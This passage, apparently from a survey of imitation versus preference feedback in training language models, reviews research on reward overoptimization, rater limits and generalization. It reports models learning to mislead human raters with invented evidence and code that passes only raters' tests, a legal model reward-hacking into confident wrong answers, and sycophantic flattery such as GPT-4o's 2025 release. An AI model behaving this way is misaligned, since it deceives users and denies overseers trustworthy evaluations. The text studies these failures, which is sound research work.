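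One of the researchers also judged 500 pairs of emails to see how many comparisons it would take to match four demonstrations. When the emails came from the original Mistral, training on these judgments never reached the demonstrated style. When they came from a model that had already imitated the four demonstrations, 500 comparisons were still too few to match DITTO. At one minute each, 500 comparisons would take over eight hours.

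This test involved one person and used offline training. The result fits the exploration limit, because the original model's emails were too unlike the researcher's own. If neither email sounds like her, choosing the better one reveals little about how she writes.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with writers trained in leading American creative writing programs. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, and readers with similar training compared the passages blind. When the models had only instructions and a few examples, the reported odds imply that these readers preferred the AI's passage about 27% of the time for quality and 29% for faithfulness to the author's style. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the figures rose to 58% and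 74%. The median cost was $81 per author, and larger collections of books brought no clear benefit.

The fine-tuned models beat other people's imitations of the authors, but they may not have written as well as the authors themselves. The study shows that imitation can remove habits that a finished chatbot still has, such as clichés. It doesn't show whether comparisons could also remove them, because it didn't train a model on comparisons of such passages.

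Preferences can also refine a style after imitation. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) reports that a model trained to write lines for fictional characters sometimes chose the right style in its written reasoning but didn't use it in the line itself. The developers generated blander versions of the lines by leaving the character's typical vocabulary out of the prompt. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the more characteristic lines, without using raters.

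### Was judging really harder than doing?

In Minecraft, comparing two attempts at a task took longer on average than demonstrating it. In *BEDD*, Milani and colleagues describe 3,049 comparisons that took 273 hours, or about 5.4 minutes each, while the average demonstration lasted 99 seconds. The times were similar only for building a house, at 6.2 minutes per comparison and 6.5 per demonstration. The judges also answered several other questions about each pair and explained their choice in writing, so a bare comparison would have been faster. At 5.4 minutes each, the competition's ten hours of feedback would have allowed only about 110 comparisons across all four tasks, compared with 9,000 at the four seconds that raters needed for short clips in the early Atari and robot experiments.

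The judges could tell good play from bad. On every task, their choices ranked both expert players above every agent, and the random agent below all the others. They called 28% to 44% of pairs a draw, depending on the task, so smaller differences may have been hard to see. Still, their comparisons could have taught the weak agents a lot. The preference-based entries' low scores are more likely due to the small amount of feedback, limited computing power and unfinished software than to the judges' errors.

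Judging doesn't seem to have been the problem with emails either, since participants in the final test consistently chose emails from the systems that had learned from their own writing. For the 17 robot tasks that stayed at zero, the obstacle was that the policy never succeeded. Human success labels were also good enough to improve the laundry-folding robots.

For literary prose, the choice of raters could have spoiled training on comparisons. Chakrabarty and colleagues also recruited 516 general readers with a college education. On quality, these readers preferred the AI passages written from instructions about 57% of the time, while the trained readers clearly preferred the human ones. The general readers also barely agreed with each other, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The trained readers scored 0.41. A reward model built from the general readers'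 choices would probably have given higher scores to prose that the trained readers disliked. A developer would have had to hire people like the trained readers to get better comparisons, whereas the authors' books already existed.

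## When raters cannot judge the work reliably

The general readers in the literary study had no trouble choosing between two passages, though they hardly agreed with each other. A rater can likewise choose between two long programs, or between two arguments about a story they have no time to read. The reward model will learn from these choices even if they are bad.

### Four situations

The results of training on hard tasks depend on the raters' abilities and on whether they notice their limits. A diner can judge a dish he couldn't cook. Someone who has read a 5,000-token story can answer questions about it, but reading it takes about fifteen minutes, so a rater given three minutes can't properly check a model's answer. A person without legal training can't draft or assess a contract, and may well know it. A novice programmer who prefers code with tidy comments can't assess the code either,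 but thinks he can.

The table assumes that the same people write the demonstrations and make the comparisons.

| Raters | Imitation | Preference feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Can judge the work but not do it | Ends near the demonstrators' low level | Can go well beyond that level |
| Can do the work but not judge it quickly | Ends at a good level | Adds little, and may do harm, unless raters get more time |
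| Can do neither, and guess | Copies poor work | Adds almost nothing |
| Believe they can judge, but are wrong | Copies the mistakes that demonstrators share | Can make those mistakes more common |

Raters who know they are guessing mostly add noise, which a developer can reduce by letting them skip pairs. Confident raters who all make the same mistake add bias, which is worse, as the worked model showed. Time pressure can cause such mistakes even among competent raters. For example, a rater without time to finish a story may favor an answer because it quotes the story and sounds confident.

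### Copying mistakes and searching for them

Suppose demonstrators answer hard questions correctly 40% of the time. Another 50% of their answers are obviously bad, and the remaining 10% are wrong but convincing. Raters approve 70% of the correct answers, 20% of the obviously bad ones and 90% of the convincing wrong ones. Let the reward be exactly the approval rate, so that the reward model makes no mistakes of its own. The formula for the optimal policy then gives these results, where a smaller $\beta$ means harder training:

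| | Correct | Obviously bad | Convincing but wrong | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 40% | 50% | 10% | 47% |
| Feedback, $\beta = 0.3$ | 58% | 14% | 28% | 69% |
| Feedback, $\beta = 0.1$ | 35% | 0.3% | 65% | 83% |
| Feedback, $\beta = 0.05$ | 7% | almost 0% | 93% | 89% |

Light training helps because the raters are good at rejecting obviously bad answers. Once training has removed those, the main way to increase approval further is to replace correct answers with convincing wrong ones. The policy with the highest approval is the worst in the table, so a developer who looked only at approval would choose it.

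Imitation training does not reward this, so the model stays near the demonstrators' level. Its failures are also easier to foresee, because a developer can find them by reading the demonstrations. Preference feedback, however, can make an error common even if it was rare in all the data anyone looked at.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model trained by reinforcement learning on an imperfect reward. Its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points, while its answers grew by an average of 86 words and included more citations and legal jargon. A score for how confident and lawyerly the answers looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to the maximum.

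### How quality rises and then falls

The reward model also mispredicts what raters want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured the effect of these errors alone. The researchers treated the InstructGPT project's six-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the large one.

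The true score first rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original. The gains in true score closely fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how strongly the reward model's mistakes reduce it later. This $\beta$ isn't the strength of the KL penalty, and both constants differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak comes at about 1,400 samples, for a gain of 1.25 standard deviations. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

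The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using tests with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models were less prone to overoptimization. A larger policy gained less from the training than a smaller one, but the quality of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping early.

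Developers can also collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model during training. If they split training into $k$ equal rounds, the formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$, assuming the constants stay the same in every round. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes retraining as slowing overoptimization with diminishing returns.

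*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods. It used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the number of comparisons matters. In a simplified model where quality follows a bell curve, they prove that

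$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in true quality, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1 and $K$ is large, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit only from 3.8 $\sigma$ to 5.2 $\sigma$. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth, the peak gain grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as the theory predicts, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The trend persisted when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

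The same rise and fall can occur when a language model grades answers against a checklist. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Periodically, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded Qwen3-8B's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% at about step 240, then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. With science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Leaving out a random part of the checklist at each step reduced the decline but didn't prevent it.

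Not every imperfect reward produces this curve. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), adding the same error to every score does no harm, while other errors can make quality fall from the start.

Most of these experiments treat the stronger model's verdict as correct, so they leave out the mistakes that human raters make. The random noise in the experiments by Aouad and colleagues isn't a good substitute for these mistakes, because real raters may all be misled in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* lists this gap between what raters choose and what people want as its main limitation.

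### Raters who approved wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this gap with real people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five people had established the right answers without a time limit. In the other, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem. Problems had an average of 34 tests each.

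Both models first imitated good examples and were then trained with reinforcement learning. For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and one on general chatbot preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests. This rule's correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters.

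The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. The students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Neither group knew which version of the model had produced an output, and both earned more for correct judgments.

| | Stories, specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programming |
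|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after RLHF | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change of −1.8 points for the stories with the general reward. With the specific reward, the raters ended up less accurate than a coin flip, so their approval had become evidence that the answer was wrong.

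The raters took at least as much care after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the stories both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs after RLHF. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, which was harder to read. Its wrong programs could also pass all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full test set but every test the rater tried. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

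When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled raters far less often. The problem therefore seems to have come from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning. But the study covers only two tasks and small models of about seven billion parameters, and it didn't vary the raters' skill or the time they had.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that the training program had cut the stories to under 500 tokens, which in about 87% of cases left too little information to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the story. A policy trained this way can only learn to sound right. In their rerun, the policy chose the same option, always A or always B, about 98% of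 the time.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both the policy and the general reward model the full story, switched to a newer model, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the policy learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell while the reward rose. They tested only this one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. For programming, they found that the training program had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and that a tight length limit may have pushed the model towards dense code.

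Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the same article. They said that cutting long texts is common and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, because people with little time can't check a long text either.

The raters did approve more wrong answers, but the objection makes a different cause more likely. The story experiments are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which the reward model can usually read the material the question is about. They are better evidence about training with a judge who can't check the facts, as happens when raters can't judge the work reliably.

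*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in a separate experiment. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's answers, an increase of 48%. In a test of marketplace advice, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead.

### Flattery

Even when work is easy to judge, raters may favor an answer because it agrees with them or with the user. Researchers call a model's tendency to seek approval in this way *sycophancy*.

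In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. To look for a cause, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's comparison data using 23 features, then tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the chance that raters would choose an answer by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

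Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error higher than the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

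These sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 samples, so they are a fair test of what hard optimization might produce. In a further test, the Claude 2 reward model picked the best of 4,096 answers from a model prompted to flatter. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its picks were sycophantic, compared with 25% for a judge who always preferred the truth.

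Imitation has this problem too. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, which increased only some kinds of sycophancy.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that raters favor agreement less than many people assume. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Much of this gap came from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the choice of raters and instructions probably matters a great deal.

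Training can turn a weak preference among raters into a strong one in the policy. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then scores the agreeable answer 0.2 higher, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy produces it about seven times as often as the other.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o, released on April 25, 2025, that flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, the developers had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They believe the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

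Before the release, the model did well on the standard tests and a small group of users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reaction. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release. Asking users couldn't reveal the problem, since the model had learned from the same kind of approval. But users had rated single answers rather than comparing them, and the company changed several things at once, so this isn't a clean test of training on comparisons.

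Sycophancy hasn't disappeared since then. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models in conversations where they should have resisted the user. The failure rates ranged from 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). An instruction to put accuracy first reduced Gemini's failure rate to 7.4%. But Gemini then failed to give users support they deserved in 41.8% of another set of cases, up from 5.5%.

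*Pander Score* (2026) measures how far a model's stated confidence in a claim shifts with the user's apparent opinion. In conversation, its scores for leading models range from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found every model it tested sycophantic, with no significant trend since 2024.

These tests can't show how much of the behavior comes from human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points across 14 models, without further training.

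### Helping raters judge better

A developer can respond by improving the raters' judgment. More time should help people who can do a task but can't judge it quickly. In the story task, the right answers came from people without a time limit, while the three-minute raters were wrong about 40% of the time even before RLHF. But raters need to be able to use the time. The specific reward model was trained on judgments from people who had no time limit but, according to Wen, couldn't read the whole story. Training against it raised the later raters' error rate by 16 points, twice as much as training against the general reward model.

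Giving raters more time also reduces how much time comparisons save over demonstrations. A rater who needs fifteen minutes to read a story could write her own answer in a few minutes more. Comparisons then save much time only if she judges several pairs after one reading, as the labelers in the book experiment did.

Better information may matter more than time. The clearest measurement here is the rise from 49% to 72% in the rerun by Chandna and colleagues. The policy could also read the full story, however, so a better-informed judge accounts for only part of the rise.

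Expertise helps when most people can neither do the work nor judge it. In the literary study, trained readers agreed with each other far more than general readers did, which suggests they were applying a common standard, though not necessarily a correct one. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something that did not show up in its user tests.

Tools help only if they check more than raters would anyway. The students in the programming study could run the code, but approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs because they tried only a few simple tests. A full set of tests would have exposed all of those errors.

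A second AI model can also catch mistakes. In the medical experiment by Yang and colleagues, the training judge credited about 40% of the checklist items even though the stronger judge rejected them. The stronger judge cost twenty times as much, so the researchers used it only for occasional checks. Such a model could write critiques that point human raters to the same errors, but a critique can be convincing and wrong.

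Wen and colleagues note that most studies of aids for raters, including critiques and automatically written tests, haven't tried them on subtle, misleading errors. An aid that finds ordinary mistakes may miss those that survive training against human judgment. Wen and colleagues tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had recognized deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the wrong programs from their own RLHF-trained model.

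## Whether a learned judge reaches further than a learned imitator

Raters who can't judge the hardest tasks can often judge easier ones of the same kind. A developer could collect human data only on the easy tasks and hope the training carries over. With demonstrations, the policy imitates solutions to easy problems and then has to solve hard ones by itself. With judgments, a reward model learns from easy problems and then scores the policy's attempts at hard ones. Judgments have an advantage here only if a learned judge generalizes to harder tasks better than a learned imitator does.

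A learned judge should help more on hard problems than on easy ones if the hard problems are just longer. Suppose a policy gets each step right 95% of the time, and a judge notices 80% of wrong steps but also objects to 1% of right ones. On five-step problems, 77% of the policy's solutions are right, and so are 95% of those the judge accepts. On twenty-step problems, the figures are 36% and 81%. But this calculation assumes that individual steps stay equally easy to judge, which is doubtful if the hard problem needs a new idea.

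### Easy and hard mathematics

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this on competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They gave their models solutions only for the easy problems, levels 1 to 3, and used step-by-step solutions by GPT-4 or ChatGPT in place of human demonstrations. The reward models learned to predict whether each step was correct. People labeled the steps in the GPT-4 data, and an automatic method estimated the labels for the ChatGPT data.

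Imitation generalized surprisingly well from easy problems to hard ones. A seven-billion-parameter model that imitated only GPT-4's solutions to easy problems solved 12.2% of the hard problems, compared with 9.9% for a model that imitated solutions to problems at every level. With ChatGPT's solutions, the figures were 14.9% and 13.7%. All four models still failed most of the hard problems.

The judge was most useful for choosing among many attempts. In *weighted voting*, the policy writes many solutions, the reward model scores each one, and the final answer with the highest total score wins. One problem asks for the length of a hallway that a robot crosses in 90 seconds, if it needs 2.5 hours to travel a kilometer. The policy gave the wrong answer, 36 meters, in 139 solutions and the correct answer, 10 meters, in 99. One of the wrong solutions mixed up hours and seconds, and the reward model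 scored it close to zero. The scores totaled 11.3 for 36 meters and 23.7 for 10 meters, so weighted voting chose the correct answer, while a majority vote would have chosen 36 meters.

A 34-billion-parameter model trained to imitate GPT-4's solutions to easy problems solved 24.8% of all test problems with a single answer. A majority vote over 256 samples raised this to 46.0%, and a vote weighted by the judge's scores over 1,024 samples reached 52.5%. The judge's advantage over plain voting was larger on the hard problems, as the step-by-step calculation predicts.

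Reinforcement learning gained much less. The table shows the share of easy and hard problems that the seven-billion-parameter models solved with a single answer.

| Training | GPT-4 data: easy / hard | ChatGPT data: easy / hard |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation on easy problems | 28.2% / 12.2% | 44.1% / 14.9% |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems with known answers | 42.0% / 14.1% | 50.8% / 15.3% |
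| Or reinforcement learning on all problems with the learned judge | 45.4% / 14.9% | 53.8% / 16.0% |

These accuracies imply that the test had about 262 hard problems. In each column, the model trained with the judge and hard problems added therefore solved about two more hard test problems than the model that practiced on easy problems alone, a difference that could easily be chance. In another run, repeated rounds of DPO with the judge's scores on all the problems reduced accuracy on hard ones from 14.9% to 10.7%.

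Later studies disagree about how much practice on easy problems helps a policy solve hard ones. *POPE* (2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning on 256 hard mathematics problems, with or without 256 easy ones. With the easy problems, the share of hard problems solved at least once in 32 tries rose faster at first but leveled off lower than without them. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports the opposite for an artificial search task, where training on easier versions let a model solve a version it had never solved before. The results may differ because every version of the search task needs the same few skills, such as backtracking from a dead end, while two mathematics problems may have little in common.

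Sun and colleagues also found that judges carried over to harder problems in programming. They trained a reward model only on introductory problems and used it to choose the best of 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter model. This raised the share of interview-level problems solved completely from 6.0% with a single answer to 10.7%. A perfect judge would have reached 18.3%. Compared with choosing a sample at random, the reward model achieved roughly two fifths of the possible gain, about the same share as on the introductory problems. On the hardest, competition-level problems, the number solved rose from one to three out of a hundred, which is too few to show much.

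### What mathematics leaves out

Neither weighted voting nor majority voting would work for summaries. A judge would have to pick one summary by best-of-n, which did worse than weighted voting in the mathematics tests and only about as well as majority voting. Sun and colleagues suspect that choosing the highest-scoring answer exploited the reward model's mistakes. Matching a majority vote is still a large improvement over a single answer, so a judge trained on easy tasks could be valuable where voting is impossible.

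The researchers also used true answers to hard problems when choosing which version of each reinforcement-learning policy to keep. They checked each version's accuracy on a separate set of problems from all five levels. A developer without checkable answers couldn't do this, and might continue training long after the reward model's score had stopped tracking quality.

An algebra step is correct for the same reasons at level 1 and level 5, but the standard for good writing may change as the task gets harder. A reward model trained on comparisons of single paragraphs could learn a lot about clear sentences but nothing about whether a novel's plot makes sense. Even within mathematics, the judges carried over best to algebra and precalculus and worst to counting and probability.

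These reward models learned from labels that marked individual steps as right or wrong. A comparison of two whole solutions contains much less information, so reward models trained on ordinary preference feedback may not do as well.

### When the labels are unreliable too

Sun and colleagues assumed that people supervise easy tasks accurately. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what happens when the supervisor makes mistakes. At OpenAI, they trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels. The small model stood in for people who supervise an AI system more capable than they are. The result is the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovers:

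$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

where the student is the larger model trained on the small model's labels, and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On 22 standard language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct, the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, the share ranged from almost nothing to over 40%, depending on how far apart the two models were. But when predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

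This is a problem for plans that rely on reward models, but it doesn't show that imitators generalize better than judges. The language tasks also involved judging, since the models only had to classify text. Of the three settings, only chess required a model to produce something. The result shows that the kind of judging RLHF depends on was much harder to learn from a weak supervisor than the kind in the language tasks. Burns and colleagues leave the reason open.

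Some remedies raised the share recovered. On the language tasks, adding a loss term that rewarded the student for keeping to its own confident predictions raised it from about 25% to nearly 80% when the weakest supervisor trained the strongest student. For reward models, first training the student to predict the text of the answers, without the preferences, added 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the best moment brought the share to between 30% and 40%, but the researchers needed the correct labels to find that moment. They didn't train any policy against these reward models, so nobody knows whether the better ones would have held up under optimization.

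The kind of mistakes a supervisor makes matters as much as the number. When Burns and colleagues replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, students could learn to do far better than their labels. When they wrote the supervisor's verdict into each question, making it trivial to copy, the share of the performance gap recovered fell from about 20% to almost zero. Human raters who favor tidy comments or confident prose make mistakes that a capable model could predict easily, so they may be closer to the second case. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from theory that a student's errors depend on how well the supervisor generalizes, and that training the student too long on the supervisor's labels makes it copy the mistakes.

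Burns and colleagues also tested directly whether imitation extends from easy problems to hard ones, by training models on the correct first moves of easy chess puzzles. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, often up to a rating of 1500 or more, but on puzzles rated 2000 and above they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. They didn't train a judge for comparison. A judge might have failed too, since good chess moves are as hard to recognize as to find.

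### Models that recognize more than they produce

A judge that reaches further than an imitator should identify good outputs even when the policy rarely produces them. Two studies tested this by using the same model as both judge and policy.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to predict whether people would find a flaw in a summary. Each model then chose between two of its own summaries. Its choices were better than random picks, and the advantage may have grown slightly with model size. The researchers found the same on artificial tasks such as addition, except where a model couldn't do the task at all.

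However, a model that recognizes a flaw may not be able to explain it. For summaries, the models' yes-or-no verdicts picked better outputs than their written critiques did, and this gap didn't shrink in larger models. That limits how much such a judge could help a rater who needs reasons. Saunders and colleagues also suggest that a model might have judged summaries partly by recognizing a particular labeler's style, which wouldn't help it judge new kinds of text.

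Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had models that had only been pretrained write 128 answers to each question and judge each one. Like Motwani and colleagues in their story-writing experiment, they use "generation–verification gap" to mean an advantage in accuracy, here the gain from keeping only the answers that the model itself rates highly. The table shows their results for the Qwen2 models on trivia questions and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles.

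| Model size (parameters) | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gain | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

On trivia, no model gained as much as one point. Recognizing the right answer takes the same memory as producing it, so a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. But a particular judge can also fail at a task that is easy to check in principle. In the theory of computation, checking a Sudoku grid is far easier than filling it in, yet only the largest models benefited. Song and colleagues think that most models had seen examples of checking mathematics during pretraining, but not of checking Sudoku.

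With nearly every method of judging, the smallest models gained nothing on mathematics problems. For larger models, the more reliable methods produced a relative gain that grew steadily with the amount of computing power used in pretraining. Relative gain is the gain divided by the room left for improvement, so a rise from 60% to 70% counts as a quarter.

When Song and colleagues kept the judge fixed and used increasingly strong models to write the answers, the gain shrank, because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. Sometimes a small judge didn't help a larger model at all. But in tests by Sun and colleagues, a reward model with seven billion parameters improved the answers of a policy with 34 billion, possibly because the reward model had learned from thousands of labeled steps, while Song's judges relied on a prompt and a few examples. When Song's models repeatedly trained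 on the answers they had approved, the gain almost vanished within two or three rounds.

### Combining weak judges

A developer without one good judge may have many poor ones. Weaver, a method by Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combines up to 33 reward models and language models prompted to act as judges. (Here the "gap" is the share of questions for which the policy produced a right answer but the judge didn't choose it. A large gap is therefore a sign of poor judging, not of judging being easier in any sense.)

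Weaver gives accurate judges more weight, and estimates their accuracy mostly from how often they agree with each other. Suppose half of all answers are right, and judges A, B and C are all better than chance and make independent mistakes. If A and B agree on 66% of answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 54%, then A must be right 90% of the time, B 70% and C 60%. Weaver also uses correct labels for about 1% of the questions, mainly to estimate how many answers are right.

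The researchers sampled 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. On average, the first answer was right 68.4% of the time and a majority vote 72.2%. Weaver reached 87.7%, close to the 91.9% a perfect judge would have reached. Averaging the scores of ten highly ranked reward models without weights gave only 69.1%, so the weighting mattered. Weaver also helped when neither the policy nor any judge had more than about eight billion parameters, reaching 70.0% compared with 57.2% for a majority vote.

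The weak point is the assumption that the judges make mistakes independently. Suppose B and C share a bias, such as favoring long answers, and therefore agree on 74% of answers instead of 54%, while everything else stays the same. The calculation would then put B's accuracy at 99%, C's at 74% and A's at 66%, so A, the best judge, would look like the worst. With 33 judges, one such pair would distort the estimates less, but a bias that most of them shared would be hard to detect. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that additional judges helped less and less because their errors on hard questions overlapped. Weaver also had trouble with a set of very difficult mathematics problems, for which few of the sampled answers were right.

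All four tests have answers that a program can check, and the researchers didn't test whether judges trained on easy questions can handle hard ones. The results show that combining many weak judges can produce a good one, at least when their mistakes differ, but they don't show that this would work for long reports or legal advice.

### Judges in unfamiliar settings

A learned judge can fail even when a new task is no harder than the old ones. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) trained simulated robots with reward models that scored their progress, then reused those models with objects in new positions, different objects or a new camera angle. Robots trained with existing reward models failed badly in these settings, while those trained with FLORA, the paper's own method, still succeeded at high rates.

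The new settings changed what the camera saw but not how difficult the tasks were, so this isn't a test of easy-to-hard generalization. Harder tasks often look different too, though, and a reward model that depends on familiar appearances would fail on them for the same reason. The problem was visible here because the simulator counted successes. A developer who trained a judge on summaries of short posts and then used it on summaries of novels would have no such count, and would have to pay people to read the novels to find the same problem.
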